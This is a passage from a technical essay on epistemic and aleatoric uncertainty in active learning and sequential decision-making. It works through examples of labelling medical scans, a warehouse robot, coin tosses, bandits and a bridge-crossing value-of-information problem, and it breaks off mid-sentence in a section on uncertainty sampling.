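# Epistemic uncertainty in active learning and in sequential decision-making

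## Labelling a fixed set of examples and acting in an unknown environment

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. People attribute aleatoric uncertainty to chance in the source of the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Machine-learning researchers use this distinction when a system has to choose what to find out next. They apply the same term, and often the same formulas, to two rather different problems. In active learning, a learner picks which examples an expert should label, to make its later predictions more accurate. In sequential decision-making, an agent acts in an environment whose workings it does not know, and its actions change the situations it meets afterwards.

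### Choosing examples to label

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unread chest scans and can pay a radiologist to read 300 of them. Each scan is an input, and the radiologist's verdict (tumour or no tumour) is its label. Supervised learning means fitting a model to labelled examples so that it predicts labels from inputs. In active learning, the learner also chooses which inputs the radiologist labels. It chooses them from the pool, a fixed set of unlabelled inputs, which here is the 10,000 scans. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) describes the aim as getting the best model with the fewest labels.

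Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, break each round into three steps. The learner scores every input in the pool with an acquisition function and takes the input with the highest score as its query. The radiologist supplies the label, and the labelled scan joins the training data. Then the learner updates its model and scores the pool again, because the new label may have made some of the remaining scans redundant. The rounds go on until the money runs out. (Some methods send a batch of queries per round instead of one.)

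Success here means low average error on the target input distribution, the distribution of inputs on which people will judge the predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write the quantity as an expected loss,

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)],$$

where $h$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss (1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, say) and $P$ is the distribution of inputs together with their labels. Let 95% of the clinic's future scans come from a new machine and 5% from an old portable one, and let the model err on 2% of the new machine's scans and on 40% of the portable one's. Its expected error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. If half of the pool happens to come from the portable machine, the same model has an error of 21% averaged over the pool. Only the weights differ between the two figures.

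The pool and the target distribution are separate, although they sometimes coincide. *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (2022) assumes that the pool and the test examples are both sampled from the target distribution. Bickford Smith and colleagues also allow for a pool of uncurated web data, much of it irrelevant to the task, and for target inputs that a researcher can see but is not permitted to label, for instance for privacy reasons.

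In all of these cases, the learner's predictions do not change the target distribution. But even a forecasting system's predictions can change what it is trying to predict. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts congestion on a network link from past data. Once operators reroute traffic because of the forecast, the forecast no longer holds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that people usually call a program's output an action when it changes what the program will observe later.

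### Acting in an unknown environment

A small delivery robot has to cross a wet warehouse floor in five steps. It has two states, upright and fallen. While upright, it can take one of two actions, driving slowly (one metre per step) or driving fast (two metres). The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. A slow step ends in a fall 1% of the time and a fast step 10% of the time, and a fallen robot stays down. The reward is the number the agent tries to accumulate, here metres covered, and a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a problem a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Murphy calls a state such as "fallen", which leads only back to itself with no further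 reward, an absorbing state.

The policy "always fast" covers 8.2 metres on average and "always slow" covers 4.9, counting the full distance for any step that begins upright. The fast policy therefore earns more reward, but 41% of its runs end in a fall, against 5% for the slow one. A safety limit is a bound that the agent must respect whatever the reward, for example that at most one run in ten may end in a fall. Of the two policies, only "always slow" meets that limit. A designer could instead subtract some number of metres from the reward for each fall, but would then have to choose that number.

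The two policies also differ in how often they lead to each state. A policy's state-visitation distribution records these frequencies for a given environment. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines it as the average of the state distributions at each time step. Under "always fast", the robot is upright 82% of the time and fallen 18% of the time. Under "always slow", the figures are 98% and 2%. An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot calculate these percentages in advance and has to run the policy to find them out.

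This matters for anything the agent learns along the way, because its data come from one policy and it may then follow another. Ross and colleagues describe a classifier that imitates an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. If it acts on its own for $T$ steps, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, because one mistake can lead to states the expert never visited. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, compared with one if the distribution of states were fixed. This is a worst case, though contrived problems do show the quadratic growth.

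The problem takes a different form when the agent learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) illustrates this with a simulated helicopter. A model fitted to flights near an expert's trajectory may be accurate there and badly wrong elsewhere. If the model makes a region with little data look better than it is, planning steers the new policy there. Ross and Bagnell describe the controller and the process that generates the data as "inextricably intertwined".

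### Belief, entropy and mutual information

Both problems require a way to represent what the learner does not know, usually a probability distribution that changes as evidence comes in. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) uses a simple example with two coins, in which the learner does not know which coin is being tossed. Suppose one coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. If the toss comes up heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by that coin's chance of landing heads, giving 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It then rescales these results to sum to one, which gives a posterior belief of 80% for the first coin and 20% for the second.

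Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its value in bits is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two possibilities has 1 bit, and an 80/20 split has 0.72. Seeing heads therefore lowered the entropy of the belief about the coin from 1 bit to 0.72.

Mutual information is the average fall in entropy over all possible observations. Tails would have produced a 20/80 split, which has the same entropy as the split after heads, so the mutual information between the coin's identity and one toss is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Starting from the entropy of the toss gives the same result, since the toss has 1 bit of entropy when the coin's identity is unknown and 0.72 bits when it is known. The average fall cannot be negative, but a particular observation can increase the entropy. If tails follows heads, the belief returns to half and half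 and its entropy rises back to 1 bit.

In experimental design, this average is called expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of a chosen unknown after an observation. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that it equals the mutual information between that unknown and the observation. The practitioner still has to choose the unknown, which is the model's parameters in the acquisition function BALD and the label of a random target input in EPIG.

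### What more data can and cannot remove

Now suppose the coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, with no value favoured at the start. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior belief about the chance of heads has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.014. That shrinking spread is the epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the next toss falls from 0.92 bits to 0.88, but more tosses will not bring it below the level set by the coin's true bias, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the same example and adds that the error of such an estimate falls with the square root of the number of tosses, so a hundred times the data makes the error roughly ten times smaller.

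Two uncertainties can have the same probabilities even if more information would reduce only one of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50%, as they would for a fair coin, but a dictionary would tell them the answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also classify uncertainty about whether the learner is considering the right family of models as epistemic. More data from the same source may not resolve this uncertainty if no model in the family fits.

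The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell in that time and others don't, and more sales records would not help. Adding the location explains much of the difference, so part of what counted as aleatoric uncertainty disappears. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) and others criticise the distinction, but the ordinary definitions are clear enough to describe the two settings. With the scans, disagreement between competent radiologists about one image is aleatoric, and ignorance of how a rare tumour looks is epistemic. With the robot, uncertainty about whether the next fast step ends in a fall is aleatoric, and uncertainty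 about whether fast steps end in a fall one time in ten or one time in a thousand is epistemic.

Exact posteriors like the coin's are rare outside small examples, so researchers often use Gaussian processes or ensembles instead. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task, often from different random starting points. Researchers treat the models' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

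Heiss and colleagues compare an ensemble to a group of doctors. If ten models each give a tumour a probability of 50%, they resemble ten doctors who all say that they cannot tell. If five models give a probability of 100% and five give 0%, they resemble doctors with contradictory diagnoses. The averaged prediction is 50% in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions leaves 0 bits of disagreement in the first case and 1 bit in the second. The reliability of this measure depends on the ensemble, however. Heiss and colleagues point out that settings such as batch size and learning rate affect how much the models differ, and that practitioners usually choose these settings without checking that difference.

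### Bandits, between the two

A doctor has two treatments and gives one of them to each patient who arrives. Treatment A has worked for 7 of 10 patients, and treatment B for 1 of 2. If the doctor starts from the same even-handed belief as in the coin example, the estimated success rate is 67% for A, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and 50% for B, with a standard deviation of 22. A looks better so far, but the doctor has more to learn about B. Researchers call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines, and they call the tension between using the option that looks best and trying the less familiar one the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

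The doctor's choice may give a patient the worse drug, but it does not affect which patient comes next. In Murphy's description, the agent's belief changes over time while the state of the environment does not. The contextual bandit adds information about each patient, such as age or symptoms, but the doctor still cannot control the sequence of patients. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the same distinction, in that a contextual bandit takes the sequence of contexts as given, whereas reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to act from reward) aims to control it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a Markov decision process as a sequence of contextual bandits in which each context depends on earlier states and actions.

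Active learning also resembles bandit problems. Murphy treats both as ways of querying a fixed but unknown function. A bandit player looks for the function's highest point, while an active learner tries to learn the whole function. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem, sequential prediction, in which data arrive one pair at a time. The agent's choices matter even less there, because its predictions do not influence what it observes later.

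### Four differences

The table sets the two problems beside each other, with bandits in the middle column.

| | Active learning | Bandits | Acting in an unknown environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is unknown | The label that belongs to an input | The reward that each action brings | The consequences of actions: which states they lead to, with what reward and what harm |
| How error is charged | As prediction error, averaged over the target input distribution | Through the reward lost by choosing a worse action | Through the decisions it spoils, including later ones |
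| Who sets the input distribution | It comes from outside the learner | Contexts come from outside; the agent chooses only the action | The agent's own behaviour produces it, together with the dynamics |
| What a query does | It returns a label | It returns a reward, good or bad, and leaves the state alone | It changes the state and may do irreversible harm |

The second row is the least obvious. Each mislabelled scan adds the same amount to the average error, so errors on one type of scan matter only in proportion to how common that type is. The robot is limited to one fall in ten runs, which rules out any speed at which more than about 2% of steps end in a fall. If the robot estimates that fast driving causes a fall on 30% of steps when the true rate is 10%, its decision doesn't change, because both rates are well above 2%. If it estimates 1% when the true rate is 3%, the error is much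 smaller, but it leads the robot to adopt a policy that breaks the limit.

The differences in these rows also do not always occur together. Ross and Bagnell consider a "generative model", meaning access that lets a researcher put the system into any state, try any action and record what happens. Simulators often allow this. The researcher then picks the inputs much as an active learner does, and a fall uses only computing time, so the last two rows resemble the column for active learning. The dynamics are still unknown, and errors in estimating them still matter through the policy that someone builds on the estimate. A real robot on a wet floor does not offer this access, so it has to drive fast to learn how often it falls at speed.

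## Measuring uncertainty by what it costs a decision

The warehouse robot could overestimate its risk of falling by 20 percentage points and still act the same way, but an error of two points led it to break its safety limit. Entropy doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the probabilities. Decision theorists also measure uncertainty by the loss a person should expect from having to act on present knowledge. By this measure, the same belief can be very uncertain for one decision and not at all uncertain for another.

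### The expected loss of the best action

Let $z$ be the unknown, $p$ a belief about it, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the uncertainty in the belief as

$$h[p] = \min_a \, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\ell(a,z)],$$

the lowest expected loss that any available action achieves. The idea goes back at least to DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, who attached a non-negative number to each state of belief and defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in that number. DeGroot thought that the number should normally follow from the use the experimenter will make of the knowledge. The statistician Philip Dawid took this further in a technical report of 1998, which is the source of the next two derivations.

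Suppose the action is a single guess at a number, and the loss is the squared error. If $\mu$ is the mean of the belief, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-z)^2] = (a-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z).$$

Guessing the mean removes the first part and leaves the variance. So anyone who pays for squared error should measure uncertainty by variance.

Now suppose the action is to announce a whole probability distribution $q$, and the loss is $-\log_2 q(z)$, which is large when the announced probability of the true outcome is small. The expected loss is

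$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[-\log_2 q(z)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The best action is therefore to announce one's actual belief, $p$, which leaves an expected loss equal to the entropy of $p$.

Other losses give other measures of uncertainty. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the uncertainty is one minus the highest probability. For the 80/20 belief about which of two coins is in play, this uncertainty is 0.2, while the entropy is 0.72 bits and the variance (with the coins numbered 0 and 1) is 0.16. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also uses the loss $\max(0,z)\cdot(a-z)^2$, which is zero for any prediction $a$ when the true value $z$ is negative. If a forecaster is sure only that $z$ lies between −100 and −1, the variance is large but the uncertainty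 under this loss is zero.

### A bridge, a road and a yard

A traveller can take a road, which always has a value of 5, or a bridge, which has a value of 10 if it holds and −100 if it collapses. The traveller thinks the bridge has a 0.05 probability of collapse. Crossing then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the traveller takes the road.

Now suppose the traveller can get a free, perfect inspection of the bridge. With probability 0.95 it shows that the bridge is sound, and the traveller crosses and receives 10. Otherwise the traveller takes the road and receives 5. The expected value rises from 5 to 9.75, so the inspection is worth 4.75, which is the most the traveller should pay for it. It is worth this much even though the entropy of the bridge's state is only 0.29 bits.

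There is also a yard, on neither route, that is wet with probability 0.5. Checking it would yield a full bit of information, but the result would not affect the traveller's choice or payoff, so the check is worth 0. A traveller who maximised expected information gain would check the yard.

The method used here comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), a book on sampling problems in business. They value each possible result of an experiment by how much the decision-maker gains from changing course because of it. A report that the bridge is weak is worth 0, because the traveller stays on the road. A report that it is sound is worth 5 and has a 95% chance of occurring, so the expected value is again 4.75.

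Raiffa and Schlaifer also derive the figure through opportunity loss, the amount by which an act falls short of the best act for the true state. Taking the road costs 5 if the bridge would have held and nothing if it would have collapsed, or 4.75 on average. Crossing costs 105 if the bridge collapses, or 5.25 on average. The smaller of the two, 4.75, is $h[p]$ when the loss is opportunity loss. In other words, the traveller's uncertainty and the value of perfect information are the same number. (This version of the loss is zero when nothing is unknown. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) achieves the same by subtracting the loss that remains under full knowledge.)

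The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs about the bridge.

| Probability of collapse | Entropy (bits) | Better choice without an inspection | Value of a perfect inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.08 | Bridge | 1.05 |
| 4.5% (1 in 22) | 0.27 | Either | 4.77 |
| 5% | 0.29 | Road | 4.75 |
| 20% | 0.72 | Road | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Road | 2.50 |

Entropy is highest at even odds, but the inspection is most valuable at 1 in 22, where the two routes are equally good and it takes the least evidence to change the traveller's choice.

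Real inspections are sometimes wrong. Suppose the inspector gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the bridge is sound or weak. A traveller who crosses only after a pass can expect 8.75, so this inspection is worth 3.75. It provides 0.12 bits, 40% of the information from the perfect inspection, but has 79% of its value. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of sampling from an inspection's value to get the net gain. At a price of 4, only the perfect inspection is worth buying.

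Neither inspection could have had a negative expected value. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives this from the shape of the payoffs. Each action's expected payoff, plotted against the probability of collapse, is a straight line, and the best available payoff follows the upper edge of these lines. That edge is convex, meaning it bends only upwards. An observation can move the belief in either direction, but the average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals the old belief. The average height of a convex curve at the new points is never below its height at the old one, so the information cannot lower the expected payoff. If no result would change the traveller's choice, all the new points lie on the same straight segment, the two heights are equal, and the information has no value.

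### Reducible by which data?

The same subtraction works for any loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the expected uncertainty reduction in $z$ from $m$ further observations as

$$\mathrm{EUR}_z(\pi,m) = h[p_n(z)] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}(z)]\big],$$

where $p_n$ is the belief after $n$ observations and $\pi$ is the policy that governs which data come next. After the imperfect inspection the traveller's expected opportunity loss is 1.00. It was 4.75 before, and the difference is the 3.75 calculated above. This is no accident. If the learner updates by Bayes' rule and averages over the data that it expects to see, the expected uncertainty reduction is Raiffa and Schlaifer's expected value of sample information. Under log loss it becomes expected information gain, with BALD and EPIG as special cases.

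Letting $m$ grow without limit splits the uncertainty into a reducible part and an irreducible remainder, both of which depend on $\pi$. The whole 4.75 is reducible if the traveller's policy is to inspect the bridge, but none of it is if the policy is to measure the yard every day forever. The belief and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't say how much of the traveller's uncertainty is epistemic without specifying the data.

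In supervised learning, this dependence can disappear under strict conditions. The policy may choose only which inputs to label, and its queries must eventually cover the input space densely. The model must be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true process, and the learner must update exactly by Bayes' rule. All such policies then eventually lead to the same predictions and differ only in how fast they get there.

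This easily fails when the model is misspecified. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the learner fits a straight line by least squares. With unlimited labels spread evenly over the range, the line predicts 0.83 at $x = 1$, where the true value is 1. If almost all the labels come from the lower half of the range, it predicts about 0.46. More labels in the same proportions would not improve either prediction, and the difference between the two comes entirely from the choice of queries. Neural networks trained by approximate methods rarely meet the conditions either.

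### The criticism of the epistemic-aleatoric split

The usual formula for splitting uncertainty has no place for the policy. It is the subtraction that separated the undecided doctors from the contradictory ones:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{EIG}_\theta}_{\text{"epistemic"}} = \underbrace{H[p_n(z)]}_{\text{"total"}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p_n(z\mid\theta)]\big]}_{\text{"aleatoric"}}.$$

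Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathrm{EIG}_\theta$ is the BALD score. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that researchers have used each of the two words for several different quantities. They have used "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data, for the randomness of the training data, for the randomness of the test data, and for the last term in the formula. They have used "epistemic" for the long-run fall in predictive entropy, for the entropy of the parameters, and for BALD. These quantities generally differ, though some coincide in special cases, so a method that estimates one of them well may estimate another badly.

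For example, suppose a learner considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The entropy of the first toss is 1 bit and the average entropy at a known bias is 0.72 bits, so BALD is 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses will reduce the predictive entropy by 0.92 bits if the coin lands heads 99% of the time, but not at all if it is fair. BALD gives the correct average reduction over the learner's beliefs, but it can be far from the reduction for a particular coin.

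*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports simulations of this kind, with a fair coin and with normally distributed data, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and with 50 repeats. When data were few, BALD was a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy. It was closer to the information about the parameters that the next observation would actually bring on average. Both errors shrank as data accumulated. A learner that acquires labels a few at a time depends on the short-run information gain, which would explain why BALD has been useful in labelling experiments. The simulations are deliberately simple (the learner can do exact Bayesian updating and is sure to find the truth eventually), and the paper does not claim that the pattern holds everywhere. But since BALD can estimate the long-run fall poorly even under these conditions, there is little reason to treat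 it as a measure of that fall in a deep network.

The criticism applies more to the formula than to the ordinary meaning of epistemic uncertainty. "Uncertainty that more data could reduce" still makes sense as long as the speaker can say which data. The source of the uncertainty matters when an agent can find out more before deciding, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that it may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide now. For example, a traveller with no inspector at hand would take the road to avoid a 5% chance of the bridge collapsing, whether that figure reflects ignorance about the bridge or the known failure rate of bridges like it.

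### Many decisions in a row

The traveller learns once and then decides once. An agent that acts repeatedly learns from its own actions, and what it learns now can help with every later choice.

Suppose a doctor has a familiar drug that cures 60% of patients and a new drug that is equally likely to cure everyone or no one. If the doctor has one patient, the familiar drug is better, with 0.6 expected cures against 0.5. If there are two patients, trying the new drug on the first gives 0.5 expected cures and shows which drug is better, so the second patient can get that one. The second patient's chance of a cure is then 1 if the new drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't, which averages 0.8. The total is 1.3 expected cures, against 1.2 for using the familiar drug twice. With ten patients, trying the new drug first gives 7.7 expected cures, against 6 for using only the familiar drug. The first trial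 of the new drug yields one bit of information in each case, but the value of that bit depends on how many patients remain.

The Bayes-adaptive decision process extends this reasoning to any unknown environment. Its central step is to treat the agent's belief $b$ about the dynamics as part of the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) calls the combination of physical state and belief a hyper-state. Each action then has two effects. It moves the physical state from $s$ to some $s'$, and the transition the agent observes changes its belief from $b$ to $b'$ by Bayes' rule. If $t$ steps remain, the best achievable value is

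$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,b,a)\, V_{t-1}(s',b') \Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P$ is the probability of the next state averaged over the belief, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) explains why the belief has to be there. The best choice in a given physical state depends on what the agent has seen so far, so a rule that looks only at the physical state cannot be optimal. Adding the belief summarises the relevant history, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

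In this equation, information raises an action's value only because $V_{t-1}$ is higher, on average, at the beliefs the action leads to. As *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it, the agent values a reduction in uncertainty only for the future reward it makes possible. For the doctor with two patients, $V_1$ is 0.6 at the initial belief and averages 0.8 after a trial of the new drug. This gain of 0.2 outweighs the first patient's expected loss of 0.1 from the trial.

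A policy that maximises this value is Bayes-optimal. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such a policy generally earns less than the best policy for an agent that knows the dynamics. For example, a doctor who knew whether the new drug worked would expect 8 cures in ten patients instead of 7.7. Bayes-optimality also depends on the agent's prior, so a Bayes-optimal agent with a bad prior can perform badly.

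### Why agents rarely compute it

The equation is usually impossible to solve, partly because the number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps. In an example from *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, there are $4^d$ hyper-states at depth $d$, or about a million after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) points out another obstacle, that the belief may have no compact description. The belief about the coin needs only a count of heads and tails, but a belief about how a walking robot responds to every possible command on every kind of floor cannot be reduced to two numbers.

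Researchers therefore use approximations. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) plans by simulating possible futures. It saves time by not updating the belief during each simulation, because applying Bayes' rule repeatedly takes a lot of computation. The method provably converges to the Bayes-optimal policy with infinitely many samples, but this guarantees little about its performance with the number that is feasible in practice. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) adds an estimate of the value of information to each action's expected reward instead of solving the whole problem. It contrasts this with an earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh that sorts states into known and unknown and treats the unknown ones as highly rewarding. An agent that weighs the possible gain from exploring can start to exploit what it knows before it is confident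 about every state.

Approximations that look only one observation ahead can miss the value of tests that are useful only in combination. Suppose the traveller's bridge now has a 20% chance of collapse, and a crude test of it is right 70% of the time. If the bridge passes once, the chance of collapse falls to 9.7%. That is still above the break-even point of 4.5%, so the traveller takes the road whatever the result, and a single test is worth 0. Two passes in a row (with independent errors) lower the chance to 4.4%, which makes crossing the better choice, so the pair of tests is worth 0.07. If each test costs 0.01, a traveller who plans both steps takes the first test, but one who values each test separately does no testing.

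### One quantity under two loss functions

One could object to the distinction between the two settings. If uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action, then an active learner and an acting agent have the same kind of uncertainty and differ only in the loss they use. The learner uses log loss or a count of errors, and the agent uses lost reward.

The definition of $h[p]$ does cover both, and it covers more than the examples suggest. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* treats the smallest expected loss as a generalised entropy and notes that it is concave, which means that mixing two beliefs never gives less uncertainty than the two have on average. Conversely, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a result by Frankel and Kamenica that every concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty arises from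 some decision problem. *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design* (Dawid and Sebastiani, 1999) describes the decision problems behind a family of design criteria based only on the variances and covariances of the unknowns. Entropy therefore can't be set apart from lost reward as a "pure" measure of uncertainty, because it is also the smallest expected loss in a decision problem where the task is to announce probabilities.

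What the objection passes over is where the weights come from. An active learner's uncertainty about its target predictions, summed over the inputs that matter, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}[\ell(a,y)]\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the target input distribution. The learner picks the best prediction for each input separately, and $\rho$ stays fixed. For an agent the corresponding expression is

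$$\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi,\theta}}\big[\ell(s,\pi(s))\big]\Big].$$

Now $\theta$ stands for the unknown dynamics, $s$ includes the agent's belief, and $d_t^{\pi,\theta}$ is the distribution of states at step $t$. This distribution replaces $\rho$ and depends on both the policy being chosen and $\theta$. The minimum has moved outside because a choice in one state changes how often the agent visits the others.

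For example, suppose the route forks beyond the bridge. One branch leads straight to the destination and the other is a detour, but the traveller doesn't know which is which. After crossing, the traveller receives 10 on the direct branch and 6 on the detour, so a guess at the fork is worth 8 on average. With a 5% chance of collapse, crossing is worth 0.95 × 8 − 5 = 2.6. A map of the fork would raise that to 4.5, which is still below the road's 5, so the map alone is worth nothing. The bridge inspection alone is worth 2.85, and the two together are worth 4.75. The map is therefore worth 1.90 to a traveller who is going to have the inspection.

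The traveller's uncertainty about the fork was one bit before and after the inspection, because the inspection gave no information about which branch was direct. The map became more valuable because the traveller might now reach the fork. No fixed weighting of separate predictions can reproduce this. If a learner had to predict the state of the bridge and which branch is direct, with a fixed weight on each error, a map would be worth the same before and after the inspection, since the two unknowns are independent. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* studies cases where a person faces two decisions side by side and the utilities add. The active learner's task is a large sum of this kind, with one small decision for each target input. The traveller's decisions at the bridge and the fork don't separate in that way, because the second arises only after a particular choice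 at the first.

(One scan's label can make another scan redundant, but this changes what the learner knows about a target input and leaves the importance of that input where it was.)

The hospital and the delivery robot also differ in the cost of sampling. Much of Raiffa and Schlaifer's analysis assumes that utility divides into a payoff from the final act and a separate cost of sampling. This suits the hospital, which pays a fee per scan and then uses its model, but not the robot, which may fall while testing fast driving and have no further choices to make.

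Active learning and sequential decision-making can share one definition of uncertainty if the loss function is general enough. Each "action" is then a complete policy, $z$ is the dynamics, and the loss is the reward that the policy forgoes. The Bayes-adaptive process uses this formulation. The two settings still differ in structure, and applying a new loss to the same predictions is not enough to get from one to the other. The agent has to learn about different unknowns, whose weights shift as it learns. A label-acquisition score with a fixed target distribution does not account for that shift.

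### From the analysis to practice

The payoffs in the bridge example are invented, but the example is enough to show that entropy and value can rank two questions in opposite orders. It doesn't show how often this happens in a pool of medical images or on a warehouse floor, or how much accuracy or reward a system loses by using the wrong score. A crude score might do nearly as well as the right one in most problems people care about, and only experiments can settle that.

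Someone also has to supply the loss function and the list of possible actions that the calculation needs. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the search for the best of all possible courses of action "hopeless" and expected the decision-maker to pick a few reasonable contenders by intuition before any formal analysis. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that it can be hard to know what the loss should be.

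A more awkward problem is that the learner computes the value of information from its own beliefs. Take the two coins again, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. The learner gives the first coin a probability of 80%, but the coin in play is the second. It calculates that one more toss should lower its entropy by 0.18 bits on average. In reality, the toss will probably come up tails and push the belief back to even odds, and the entropy will rise by 0.14 bits on average. The toss is still useful because it moves the belief towards the truth, but the learner's estimate of the change in entropy has the wrong sign.

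A model's uncertainty can also be too high. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* fits a Gaussian process to two points on a smooth S-shaped curve, at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$. The model's variance halfway between them is about 0.97. Its prediction there happens to match the curve exactly, so the expected squared error is only 0.01, all from noise in the data. The paper concludes that people should test a model against outside data before they trust it, rather than rely on the model's own uncertainty.

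A wrong belief can also lead an agent to skip the observation that would correct it. Suppose the bridge has a 5% chance of collapse but the traveller believes the chance is 1%. Under that belief, a perfect inspection is worth 1.05, so if it costs 2, the traveller declines it and crosses. The traveller expects 8.9 from crossing, but the true expected value is 4.5. Inspecting first would have had an expected value of 7.75 after subtracting the cost of the inspection.

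## Experiments on choosing which examples to label

Labelling experiments measure how much accuracy a learner gains or loses by choosing its queries with one score instead of another. Researchers take a labelled dataset, hide most of the labels, and reveal one each time the learner makes a query. They retrain the model as labels are revealed and measure its accuracy on a separate test set, which stands in for the target input distribution. Most of these experiments also include a learner that picks its queries at random, because a score is worth computing only if it beats random choice.

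### Uncertainty sampling

In uncertainty sampling, the learner queries the input whose label its current model predicts least confidently. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) lists three common uncertainty scores. The first is the entropy of the predicted label, $H[p(y\mid x)]$. The second, least confidence, is one minus the highest predicted probability. The third uses the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two most probable labels, with a smaller margin meaning higher uncertainty.

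All three scores rank the pool in the same order when there are only two possible labels, but they can rank it differently when there are three. An input with predicted probabilities of 50/50/0 has a margin of zero and an entropy of 1 bit, while one with 40/30/30 has a margin of 10 points and an entropy of 1.57 bits. A learner using margins would query the first input, and one using entropy would query the second.

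All of these scores measure uncertainty about the candidate's own label, wherever that uncertainty comes from. A blurred scan that radiologists will always dispute gets a high score, and similar scans go on getting one however many of them the learner has had labelled. Nguyen and colleagues tried to take this part out of the score. Their simplest version uses a Parzen window classifier, which predicts a label from the labelled examples within a fixed distance of the new input. Let $\theta$ be the chance that an example in this window belongs to class 1, $L(\theta)$ the probability of the labels seen there, and $\hat\theta$ the value that fits them best. The support for each class is

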